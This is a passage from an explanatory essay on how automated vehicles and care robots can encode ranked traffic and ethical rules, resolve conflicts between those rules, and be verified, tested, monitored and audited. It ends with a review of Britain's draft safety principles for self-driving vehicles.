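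The rulebook then ranks the rules. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that $x$ violates less:

$$x \precsim y \iff \text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ some higher-ranked } r' \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

If every rule has its own rank, the planner compares two paths the way we put words in alphabetical order. It starts with the top rule and moves to the next only if the paths tie. No outcome is forbidden outright, because a vehicle has to do something even when all its options are terrible.

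The ranking can also leave some pairs of rules unranked. A regulator could publish a short rulebook and let developers complete it in three ways: ranking two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank into one score, or adding a new rule at the bottom. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these steps reverses a strict preference in the original rulebook. They think national or global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability after public debate. In 2019 nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules. The team estimated complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

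### Giving a cyclist room

A vehicle 1.9 metres wide is behind a cyclist on a road with a double solid line. The lane is 3.5 metres wide, the cyclist takes up the metre nearest the kerb, and the clearance rule requires a gap of 1.5 metres. The opposite lane is empty.

| Path | Clearance shortfall | Distance over the line | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay behind | 0 | 0 | 40 s |
| Pass within the lane | 0.9 m | 0 | 0 |
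| Cross the line a little | 0.5 m | 0.4 m | 0 |
| Cross far enough to leave 1.5 m | 0 | 0.9 m | 0 |

The rule against collisions ranks first, but none of these paths causes a collision. There are six ways to rank the other three rules.

| Ranking, highest first | Path chosen |
| --- | --- |
| Clearance, line, delay | Stay behind |
| Line, clearance, delay | Stay behind |
| Clearance, delay, line | Cross far enough |
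| Delay, clearance, line | Cross far enough |
| Line, delay, clearance | Pass within the lane |
| Delay, line, clearance | Pass within the lane |

Ranking the rule to give the cyclist room above the rule against crossing the line is not enough to make the vehicle cross, because it can obey both rules by staying behind the cyclist. It crosses only if avoiding delay also ranks above the rule against crossing the line. The public body would therefore also have to decide how much a passenger's time matters.

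The choice is simpler if the obstacle isn't moving, because staying behind it leaves the vehicle stuck. Censi and colleagues tested their planner with a stationary vehicle in the lane and a high-ranked rule against being blocked. The planned path crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked above lane keeping, but stayed in the lane and passed too close to the stationary vehicle when they swapped the two rules.

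None of the six rankings leads to the compromise of crossing the line a little, because any improvement on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. A developer could allow compromises by giving clearance and the line equal rank and adding the squares of the two distances. Passing within the lane and crossing fully would both score 0.81, and crossing a little would score 0.41, which is best because lower scores are better. But the developer would then be deciding how many centimetres over the line are worth a centimetre of the cyclist's room.

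Strict ranking also causes problems when collisions are uncertain. If the top rule's score were the probability of a collision, a difference between one in ten million and two in ten million would decide what the vehicle does, and it might never overtake. The score needs a tolerance below which risks count as equal.

A ranking can also protect the company while putting other people at greater risk. In another test, Censi and colleagues' planner received input indicating that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, too late for the car to stop. When all collisions were treated alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When avoiding collisions that would be its fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane, where the impact would be faster.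 That may reduce the company's legal liability, but it's hard to see why the people in either vehicle would prefer it.

### When experts would break a traffic rule

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) put nearly the same case to 18 specialists in automated vehicles. In their video, a passenger is on the way to an important meeting when the car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The road has a double yellow line and no safe passing zone is in sight, but the opposite lane is empty.

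The researchers asked the experts what would happen next and why, and some also volunteered what *should* happen. Several of these said that the vehicle should overtake, even if this broke the rule. Only one, the sole legal specialist among the experts, said that it should stay behind. Because the questions did not ask everyone for a preference, these answers don't show how many of the experts held each view.

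Some experts thought staying behind the cyclist was safer because it avoided a risky manoeuvre, while others thought overtaking was safer because it kept traffic flowing. Several added that a car following closely can make a cyclist uncomfortable. Some of the disagreement was about the facts. One expert said that UK law allows drivers to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph, while others assumed that overtaking was illegal. A few expected the person in the car to take over and pass the cyclist, which a passenger in a driverless taxi can't do.

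Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines from these answers. The first is that safety always comes first. The second is that the vehicle should act pragmatically when strict obedience to the law would conflict with values such as comfort, efficiency or the environment, provided safety is fully maintained. The third is that the vehicle should obey the law by default, with limited exceptions when doing so conflicts with something more important.

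For the cyclist, this is close to ranking clearance first, delay second and the line third. But "fully maintained" is too vague for a planner. Overtaking where the road ahead offers no safe passing zone nearly always adds some risk of a head-on crash compared with staying behind, so a strict reading of the guideline forbids the manoeuvre that several of the experts wanted. To permit it, a regulator would have to state how much extra risk is acceptable, or how far ahead the vehicle must be able to see an empty lane.

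### Testing a rulebook on 65 drivers

A rulebook also has to handle combinations of rules that its designers never discussed. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) checked how often a rulebook matched the choices of ordinary drivers. They built 92 simulated traffic scenarios and 576 ways of driving through them, many of them deliberately bad. Sixty-five people, each with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, watched pairs of videos of the same scenario and picked the more reasonable driving. The participants made 40,560 choices between 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair.

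The crowd split 60–40 or closer on 180 of the pairs, while more than 90% chose the same video on 763 pairs. The researchers used all the choices to estimate a score for each way of driving, and treated the higher-scoring one as the right answer.

Experts had written 14 rules and ranked them without seeing these data. They ranked avoiding collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users first, avoiding collisions with vehicles second, and speed limits and lane keeping near the bottom. For the 118 pairs that the ranking could not separate, the researchers used a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions learned from the data. They compared this combined method with models that used the same 14 violation scores but learned entirely from the crowd's choices.

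| Model | All pairs | Crowd split 60–40 or closer | More than 90% agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rulebook with small decision tree | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% | 56.5% | 86.4% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of violations) | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
| Random forest (a vote among many decision trees) | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |

The rulebook did about as well as the simpler learned models and slightly worse than the random forest, but its mistakes were less alarming. In one pair of videos, the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle, and 29 of 34 people preferred the video in which it hit the vehicle. The logistic regression and the random forest both ranked the pedestrian collision as better. Averaged preference models can fail in the same way, because enough small advantages can outweigh a serious harm in any weighted sum.

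The crowd's choices also showed a weakness in strict ranking. In another pair, one path passed far too close to a vehicle on the right, while the other went slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranked being on the wrong side of the road as the more serious violation, but all 14 people preferred the path that did this. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher-ranked rule when they fall below a threshold learned from data.

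The scenarios contained no bicycles, traffic lights or stop signs, and the other road users never reacted to the car. So this test provides no direct evidence about how people would rank giving a cyclist enough room against not crossing a solid line.

### What the 84% figure means

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) tried a different rulebook on the same data. They grouped their rules and ranked the groups, which makes the ranking much easier to adjust. For this test, they put safety-critical rules first, then rules about staying on the correct part of the road, then clearance and other rules that make driving safer and more predictable.

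The rulebook matched the crowd's preference 80.9% of the time, or 81.8% after Chang and colleagues tuned thresholds such as how close is too close. For comparison, they cite Helou and colleagues' finding that the median annotator agreed with the crowd's overall preference in about 84% of cases. Chang and colleagues attribute much of the rulebook's remaining disagreement with the crowd to people's disagreement with one another.

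A rulebook could score higher than 84%. For example, if three in four people prefer the same video in every pair, each person agrees with the majority 75% of the time on average, but a rulebook that always picks the majority's choice scores 100%.

Human disagreement does limit the score in another way, because the right answer is uncertain when people are evenly split. If the labels for the 180 closest pairs were random and all the others were correct, the best possible model would still score about 95%. The earlier rulebook was wrong on about 13% of the pairs where more than 90% of people agreed. Disagreement can't explain these roughly 100 errors, which make up more than a quarter of the rulebook's mistakes.

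The 84% is still a useful benchmark because it shows how often a typical driver agrees with the crowd. A rulebook at 81% does nearly as well, which is impressive for a ranking that anyone can read, but the crowd did not include people who don't drive.

Chang and colleagues also let the ranking vary between scenarios, keeping the safety-critical rules on top. Agreement rose to 85–86%. In one scenario, several pedestrians came close to the car. The standard ranking favoured an evasive lane change to give them more room, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had closed the gap. The researchers suggest that rules should distinguish violations the vehicle causes from those other people cause.

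Some of the improvement may come from fitting chance patterns. Each scenario had 24 possible rankings of the four remaining groups but only about 18 pairs for choosing among them, and the researchers appear to have scored each ranking on the same pairs they used to select it. A vehicle on the road would also have to recognise which kind of scenario it was in before it could pick the right ranking.

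Details inside a rule can matter as much as its rank. When Chang and colleagues required only the centre of the car, instead of its whole body, to stay on the correct side of the road, the preferred path changed in 69 pairs and agreement fell from 81% to 79%. Changing how the software decides whether a nearby vehicle is in front or to one side altered only 23 preferences but changed the deciding rule 251 times. An investigator who asked why the car chose its path would therefore often get a different explanation for the same behaviour.

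### One cost instead of a ranking

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) add several ethical principles together instead of ranking them strictly. Their planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each path poses to every road user. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers estimate harm from the masses and speeds involved, the angle and the point of impact, and deliberately leave out age and gender.

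If $R_i$ is the risk to person $i$, $H_i$ is the harm that person would suffer in a collision, and there are $n$ people, the cost of a path's risks is

$$J_{risk} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

$$J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i \qquad J_E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} |R_i - R_j| \qquad J_M = \left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma}$$

$J_B$ is the average risk. $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between two people, so it penalises unequal risks. $J_M$ penalises the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. Because $J_M$ ignores probability, it is shrunk by $\gamma$, which is at least 1. $J_R$ is a discount for people responsible for the danger. The weights $w$ set how much each principle counts.

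This example uses invented risks to show how the first three terms might compare two ways of passing the cyclist. Staying in the lane endangers only the cyclist, who would suffer a harm of 0.5. Crossing the line carries a small chance of a head-on crash, with a harm of 0.6 each to the passenger and an oncoming driver. All the weights are 1, $\gamma$ is 10, and every figure is in thousandths.

| | Pass within the lane | Cross the line |
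| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyclist's risk | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Passenger's risk | 0 | 0.9 |
| Oncoming driver's risk | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average risk, $J_B$ | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Inequality, $J_E$ | 1.33 | 0.47 |
| Worst harm, $J_M$ | 0.98 | 6.05 |
| Total cost | 2.98 | 7.18 |

Both options have the same average risk. Crossing the line is better on equality, and staying in the lane is better on worst-case harm. With $\gamma$ at 10, the vehicle stays in the lane. If $\gamma$ is 20, the worst-harm term almost vanishes, the totals become 2.00 and 1.17, and the vehicle crosses. Few people could say which value of $\gamma$ is right, though they can argue sensibly about whether a cyclist should bear more risk than a passenger.

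Geisslinger and colleagues add a maximum acceptable risk, which works more like a rule. The vehicle may take a path that exceeds this limit only if no path stays within it. With a limit of 0.001 per person, the vehicle couldn't pass within the lane, whatever the weights. Among paths within the limit, the planner also considers travel time and comfort. If every path exceeds the limit, it considers only risk. The limit provides the tolerance that a strict ranking of collision probabilities lacks, and a regulator could debate the number in public. The researchers leave the limit and the weights open, and think a consensus among road users should determine both.

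The most troubling part is the responsibility discount, published as $J_R = \sum_i r_i R_i$, where $r_i$ runs from 0 for someone with no responsibility to just below 1. It is meant to make a responsible person's risk count less without ever making it advantageous to endanger them. But $J_B$ is divided by the number of people, $n$, and $J_R$ is not. With three people and an $r_i$ of 0.5, a responsible person's risk would have a negative weight of 1/3 − 1/2 across these two terms, so endangering that person would lower this part of the cost. Dividing $J_R$ by $n$ as well would fix this.

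Even with that correction, a child who ran into the road from behind a parked car could count for less than an adult on the pavement. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that software can't easily distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life. They hope the discount will discourage people from stepping out in front of vehicles they know will stop, but that seems a weak reason to give a child less protection.

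The researchers tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, with equal weights and without the responsibility term, and compared it with a selfish planner that considered only its own vehicle's risk. Among the 100 highest risks, the ethical planner lowered the risks to pedestrians, cyclists and others outside the vehicle, while the risks to its own vehicle stayed similar. But in the simulated crashes, vulnerable road users suffered about the same harm under both planners. The researchers attributed this to errors in the risk estimates and the small number of crashes. The simulations therefore support the claim that the formula redistributes estimated risk, but they do not yet show that it protects vulnerable road users from injury.

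### Rules with "unless" for a care robot

Violation scores work well for quantities such as distance and collision energy, but many of a care robot's decisions are harder to score, such as whether to call a nurse or keep a secret. SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns, are meant for such decisions. Townsend and colleagues introduced them in 2022 so that lawyers, ethicists and care staff could write a robot's rules in nearly ordinary language. Each rule has a default action, followed by exceptions that begin with "unless".

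Imagine a robot on night duty in a care home. A nurse writes this rule for it:

- When a resident gets out of bed at night, alert the staff within one minute,
- *unless* the resident has asked for privacy, in which case ask whether they need help,
- *unless* they don't reply within 30 seconds, in which case alert the staff.

Each exception overrides the line above it. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) deals with compiling such rules into a form that software can reason about. The nurse's rule becomes three instructions, exactly one of which applies whenever a resident gets up.

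| Asked for privacy? | Replies within 30 seconds? | Robot's action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | Not asked | Alert the staff |
| Yes | Yes | Ask, and leave it at that |
| Yes | No | Ask, then alert the staff |

A residents' representative adds a rule that when a resident asks for privacy, the robot must tell nobody about their movements for an hour. Both rules seem reasonable, and the robot can obey both on most nights. But suppose a resident asks for privacy at 2:00, gets up at 2:10 and doesn't answer. The nurse's rule requires an alert by 2:11, and the representative's rule forbids one until 3:00.

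Researchers have built tools that search for such conflicts before anyone switches the robot on. The tools look for a possible sequence of events in which no action would satisfy every rule, and show it to the people who wrote the rules. They can also find redundant rules, which add nothing to the others. A careful reader might spot a problem in two rules, but would probably miss some in fifty rules from five professions, each with its own exceptions and time limits.

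Once a tool has found the conflict, people have to resolve it. The representative might add "unless the resident does not answer when asked if they need help". A nurse would then also come when a resident is only ignoring the robot, so the representative may want a longer wait than 30 seconds. The nurse may want a shorter one, in case the resident has fallen. The wait they choose sets the trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards.

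The same form would suit some traffic laws. "Do not cross a solid line, unless the cyclist ahead is travelling below 10 mph and the opposite lane is clear" is easy to read and to check. But unlike a rulebook, a rule in this form doesn't measure how bad each violation is, so a robot or vehicle that can't avoid breaking a rule has no basis for choosing the smallest breach.

### Settling conflicts by argument

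The nurse and the representative can meet and rewrite their rules, but they won't foresee every conflict. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) proposes a component that settles the remaining conflicts while the system is running. The component stores each stakeholder's norms separately and uses formal argumentation, a branch of logic in which arguments attack one another. The system can accept an argument if accepted arguments defeat everything that attacks it.

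Suppose the representative never added her exception, and the resident is silent at 2:11. One argument is that the robot should tell nobody because the resident asked for privacy, and the other is that it should alert the staff because she got up and isn't answering. The arguments conflict, and nothing breaks the tie. Jiminy has three ways to resolve the conflict and tries them in order.

The system first checks how all the stakeholders' arguments relate. For example, the care home's lawyer may have supplied a norm that a request for privacy lapses when someone could be hurt. An argument based on that norm defeats the argument for privacy, and if nothing attacks the lawyer's argument, the robot alerts the staff.

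If that fails, Jiminy combines the stakeholders' norms to build arguments that none of them could make alone. For example, the representative might accept an alert whenever a resident has fallen, without specifying how a robot would detect a fall. The manufacturer might have specified that a thud followed by silence counts as a fall. Together, these norms create a new argument for an alert, based partly on the representative's norm.

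Jiminy uses a precedence rule only if both methods fail. The rule sets whose view prevails in that situation. For example, it might be the nurse's in a possible emergency and the resident's at other times.

This approach differs from voting because repeating an argument doesn't make it stronger. Fifty relatives who all want an alert for the same reason count no more than one. That is an advantage if they all rely on the same mistaken belief, but a disadvantage if the number of people who care should matter. The approach also helps stakeholders who have the resources to write many detailed norms, so a manufacturer with a legal department will probably supply more arguments than a resident with dementia.

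Jiminy can at least show which argument defeated which, so a family could find out why the nurse came in. There seems to be no published trial with real residents, and someone still has to write the precedence rules. If the manufacturer writes them, it will decide the hardest cases, including those where its own interests conflict with the resident's.

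## Checking that the system complies

Someone other than the rule writer needs to check that the vehicle follows the rules. Developers can do some of this checking before release and some while the vehicle is driving. Some problems appear only in the records afterwards.

### Proving that a module picks the best option

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a written specification. One common method is model checking, in which a program searches every situation the software could face for one that breaks a stated property.

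Suppose a decision module chooses between holding speed, steering and braking. It gives each option a severity of 0 (no rule broken), 1 (a minor traffic rule broken) or 2 (somebody at risk of injury). That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible cases. A proof must show that the module never picks an option when another has a lower severity.

The programmer writes: "Hold if holding is no worse than steering. Otherwise, steer if steering is no worse than braking. Otherwise, brake." The model checker finds four cases where this reasonable-looking rule breaks the property.

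| Severity of holding | Severity of steering | Severity of braking | Module picks | Best option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Hold | Brake |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | Hold | Brake |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | Hold | Brake |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Hold | Brake |

In all four, the code selects holding without comparing it with braking. Ten randomly chosen tests would miss this mistake about one time in five. Once the programmer corrects it, passing all 27 cases proves the property.

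In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues proved a property like this for software that selects plans using a ranked list of ethical principles. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the software selects a plan that violates a principle only if every other available plan is worse.

A related experiment used a robot that could stop people from falling into a hole. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) gave the robot's decision module four actions, each of which could have any, all or none of four bad outcomes: the human or the robot falling into the hole, and either of them being in a collision. That gives 16 possibilities per action and 65,536 combinations across the four actions. They proved that the module would choose an action predicted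 to leave the human in the hole only if every other action was predicted to do the same.

Formal verification needs an explicit ranking. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, accept that it may currently be impossible for systems that learn their ethics purely from data, which leaves ordinary testing. A driving policy trained on raters' scores is therefore hard to verify formally, although a developer could verify a separate module that vetoes some of its plans.

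The ranking must also have no cycles. No program could satisfy the property if the module took its ranking from majority votes that formed a cycle, as the three judges' votes on braking, steering and holding did.

### What the proof leaves out

Suppose the sensors miss the half-hidden pedestrian as the corrected module drives towards her. The module receives a severity of 0 for holding speed, so it holds speed. It has done exactly what the proof guarantees, but it may hit her. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that their software picks the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". Fisher said in a talk at a 2015 workshop that verifying such software establishes what the system tries to do and why, which can differ from what it does.

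Perception is usually the weaker part. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) puts the error rate of learned classifiers on common tasks at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. The most demanding level in industrial safety standards has a target of at most 1 failure in 10,000 uses. A vehicle can observe the same pedestrian many times, which helps unless a parked van blocks every view.

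A module can also choose correctly at every step and still get into a position where every option is bad. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield put their robot on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle and two simulated people who might walk towards it. They proved that a person never fell in if the robot believed that they were in danger and that it had a safe path to them. But the robot's first move always took it to a far corner, the nearest safe point to its goal, and this often left the hole between the robot and the second person. The second person fell into the hole about 72% of the time. Similarly, a proof that a vehicle's module chooses correctly would still hold if the vehicle passed a parked van too fast and had only bad options when somebody stepped out.

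The priorities themselves can be wrong, even if everyone affected has approved them. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart-home program that had to get people out of a burning house at night. It followed the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The programmers scored the residents' safety at +10 and having the lights on at −1, because lights use electricity. People could see their way out only with the lights on, so turning them on counted as a bad means to a good end, and the program ruled out evacuating the house.

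Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved that model without noticing the problem, so they recommend also checking specific scenarios where the right answer is clear. For an uncrewed aircraft making an emergency landing, they ranked harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. They then checked every combination of four landing sites to confirm, for example, that the aircraft would land on an empty road only if no empty field was available. A public body could write similar scenarios for road vehicles, with the expected choice in each, before any developer submits a design.

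### How many clean tests are enough

Scenario tests run the whole vehicle or a simulation of it, so they can catch perception failures that a proof leaves out. They estimate how often the vehicle breaks a requirement, such as leaving a cyclist 1.5 metres. If the true violation rate is $r$, the probability of $n$ independent tests without a violation is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the tests cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

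$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. The table extends it to tests with a few violations.

| Violations in 3,000 tests | Observed rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% |

If a fleet meets 10,000 such scenes a day, a limit of 0.1% is compatible with ten violations a day.

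The limit also applies only to the mix of scenes tested. If 300 of the 3,000 tests involved a cyclist, finding no violations gives an upper limit no tighter than 1% on the violation rate around cyclists. Three thousand slight variations on one junction provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent tests, because the same blind spot could affect them all.

Developers can also pass by chance if they submit enough versions. Suppose ten software versions all have a true violation rate of 0.1%, and each gets 3,000 new tests. Each version has a 5% chance of showing no violations, so there is a 40% chance that at least one of them passes. The assessor should ask for the results of every version, and keep some scenarios secret so developers cannot tune their software to them.

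### Monitoring a traffic rule on the road

A runtime monitor is software that checks whether a vehicle is following a rule as it drives. The rule must be in a form a computer can evaluate. Engineers often use temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "within five seconds" to ordinary logic.

German law requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025) translates "far enough" into a distance. If $v$ is the vehicle's speed, $a$ is its strongest braking and $t$ is its reaction time, and $v_{ahead}$ and $a_{ahead}$ are the speed and strongest braking of the vehicle ahead, then

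$$d_{safe} = \frac{v^2}{2a} - \frac{v_{ahead}^2}{2a_{ahead}} + v\,t$$

The first term is the vehicle's braking distance, the second is that of the vehicle ahead, and the third is how far the vehicle travels before it reacts. With $\mathbf{G}$ for "always", the rule becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{a vehicle is ahead} \;\rightarrow\; \text{gap} > d_{safe}\big)$$

Suppose an automated vehicle is following another vehicle, both at 50 km/h, and reacts in half a second. If it can brake at 7 m/s² and the vehicle ahead at 8 m/s², it needs a gap of 8.7 metres. If an engineer assumes it can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 14.2 metres. A recorded gap of 10 metres passes under the first assumption but fails under the second. Whoever chooses these numbers is therefore making a safety judgement that the law left open.

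Other rules have deadlines. *ProbGuard* (2025) gives the example of a rule that a vehicle must move off within 100 time units of a light turning green if nothing is in the way. If the vehicle is still stationary after 60 units, it has neither obeyed nor broken the rule, so an ordinary monitor has to wait. *ProbGuard* instead estimates how likely a breach is, which could allow the vehicle to act before one happens.

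Translating a whole traffic code into temporal logic by hand is slow. *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025) describes a system called TR2MTL that uses language models to translate written traffic rules. A lawyer would still need to check the result, because a monitor will enforce a mistranslated rule as if it were correct.

Monitors can also share the vehicle's blind spots. If the sensors miss a vehicle ahead, the condition "a vehicle is ahead" evaluates to false and the monitor reports no violation. A monitor with its own sensor would help, as would a later review of the raw recordings.

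### Comparing outcomes between groups

After vehicles enter service, auditors can compare what happened to different groups of road users. *Automated vehicles*, the British government's consultation paper, quotes figures from Waymo's research on 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo claims that its vehicles had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists. Audits should break down results by group in this way. The figures are encouraging, but they come from the company itself and cover only American roads.

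Results from smaller fleets will be much less certain. Suppose human drivers would have injured 200 people over the same distance, including 20 cyclists, and the automated fleet injured 100, including 14 cyclists. The fleet is clearly safer overall. It also injured 30% fewer cyclists, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 62% fewer to 17% more, so an auditor could not yet rule out that cyclists were worse off. Near misses and passing distances would give the auditor more data sooner, but the auditor would have to show that they predict injuries.

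Outcome figures also don't show why a group did worse. The cause could be a detector that misses dark clothing, a rule that ranks lane keeping above clearance, or a panel of judges who underestimate how far cyclists wobble. To tell these causes apart, the auditor needs records of what the vehicle detected, which rule determined its action and what each judge said.

### Auditing the aggregation rule

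All four kinds of check could also be used on an aggregation rule. The table applies them to the draft safety case's rule for restarting beside a school bus, which requires two operators to answer "No" when asked whether the signals are active.

| Check | What it can establish about the rule | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model checking | No combination of answers, silences and delays lets the car restart without two "No" answers | Whether the operators are right |
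| Scenario testing | How often both operators make the same mistake on recordings with known answers | Kinds of scene missing from the recordings |
| Runtime monitoring | Whether the car had two recent "No" answers each time it restarted | Two wrong answers that match |
| Records and audits | How often dissenters were right, and who was harmed when the rule failed | Mistakes that nobody discovered |

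Model checking is easy here because two operators who can each answer "Yes", "No" or nothing produce only nine combinations. It is more useful when answers can be delayed. Suppose the first operator correctly answers "No". A child then runs up, the driver switches the signals back on, and the second operator answers "No" about an image from before the change. The car now has two "No" answers and restarts. A model checker that included delays would find this sequence, and the developer could then require both answers to be about the current scene.

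An audit is probably the most valuable check on an aggregation rule, because it is the only one that compares the judges' answers with what happened on the road. For each decision, the log should contain:

- the exact question, and the image or video that each judge saw
- each judge's answer and the time they gave it, before they saw anyone else's
- their probability estimate, if the system asked for one, and any reason they gave
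- missing and late answers
- the software's own estimate
- the version of the aggregation rule, with its weights and action threshold
- what the vehicle did, and what a later review found

The log should include dissenting votes even when they didn't change the decision. Suppose three operators decide 1,000 restarts by majority vote, and a later review finds that 11 decisions were wrong. If the log contains only the final decisions, the company knows its error rate is 1.1% but has little information about how to reduce it. If the log also contains each operator's vote, it might show that 900 decisions were unanimous, with 3 mistakes, and 100 were split, with 8. A senior operator could then catch up to 8 of the 11 mistakes by reviewing only the 100 split decisions.

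The log should also identify each operator by a stable code, so that analysts can estimate each operator's calibration and check whether certain people tend to make the same mistakes. But if managers use the log to punish operators who disagree with their colleagues, operators will soon report very little disagreement.

### Britain's draft principles

Under the legal test in Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must be able to travel "autonomously", safely and legally. According to Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain*, "autonomously" means that nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate driving intervention". A developer therefore can't rely on a safety driver to pass the test, but a remote operator who only answers queries from the vehicle seems compatible with the definition.

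The Act requires the Secretary of State for Transport to prepare a statement of safety principles. The minister must have particular regard to it when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle, and must publish a report each year on how the whole fleet performs against it. The consultation on the draft ran from 17 June to 9 September 2026, according to the National Law Review. Under its ten principles, self-driving vehicles should:

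1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
8. interact safely with the emergency services
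9. drive themselves only within the limits they were designed for
10. take account of the place where they operate, including when a developer compares them with human drivers.

The draft does not rank these principles, so it can't serve as a rulebook. When a police officer waves traffic across a solid line, the first principle might count against crossing and the eighth in favour. The vehicle's developer has to decide which principle takes priority, and the government's assessors must then decide whether they agree.

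The minimum standard is the safety of "careful and competent" human drivers. The government regards this as higher than the average, because the average includes drivers who are tired, distracted or drunk. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had earlier consulted on this standard and two alternatives: being as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and being safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which standard to use.

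The government's method is to test behaviour, on the assumption that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers. This is plausible but not guaranteed. A vehicle could drive well in every test and still have a rare fault that no careful human shares, such as failing to recognise a person carrying a large mirror. The annual report on the fleet should eventually reveal such faults if they cause enough crashes, but only after people have been hurt.

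### Objections to the draft

The sixth principle is the closest the draft comes to a rule about who bears the risk, but its wording is weaker than the policy behind it. In the same document, the government states that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group, yet the principle's ban on "disproportionate" increases seems to allow proportionate ones. The draft also does not explain what an increase should be proportionate to. If a fleet halved deaths among car occupants and raised deaths among cyclists by 2%, a developer could argue that the increase was small compared with the benefit.

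Clinch and Chamberlayne, of the law firm Stewarts, object to other parts of the wording. Under the draft, a vehicle should "seek to minimise" risk, but they would require it to take active steps. They also think "considerate around" vulnerable people sounds weaker than the careful and competent standard. They criticise the draft for not expressly covering cyber resilience, data collection or monitoring. The government replies that such matters fit better in other parts of the regulatory framework.

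It gives the same answer for explainability, which it also left out of the principles. This matters for aggregation rules because a vehicle could satisfy all ten principles in testing without anyone being able to reconstruct whose judgement determined what it did. The later regulations therefore need to require records that show this. Insurers also want access to vehicle data, partly to establish whether a person or the software was in control when a crash happened, according to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

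techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* gives the technology industry's view. The trade body supports the careful and competent standard and the choice of behaviours over numerical targets. It asks for more guidance, and for assessors to apply the principles flexibly, in proportion and in context. That would prevent some absurd results, such as failing a vehicle for briefly crossing a line to avoid a child. It would also give more power to whoever decides what the context justifies.

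Some campaigners want numerical standards instead. In the United States, Families for Safe Streets proposes that automated vehicles should be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average, and never worse in any of the operating conditions they are approved for, according to Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026). The second requirement prevents good results on easy roads from hiding bad ones elsewhere. But it doesn't check results separately for each group of people, so the vehicles might still pass even if cyclists were worse off everywhere.

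It would also take a long time to check. Human drivers have about one death per 74 million miles, so by the rule of three, showing a tenfold improvement would take about 2.2 billion miles without a death. The British government gives similar reasons for rejecting a numerical target, adding that collision data from some police forces are unreliable and that nobody can know at authorisation how many crashes a vehicle will have. These are good reasons not to make a death rate the test for authorisation, but weaker reasons against publishing a target for later years or setting a numerical limit for something frequent, such as passing cyclists too closely.

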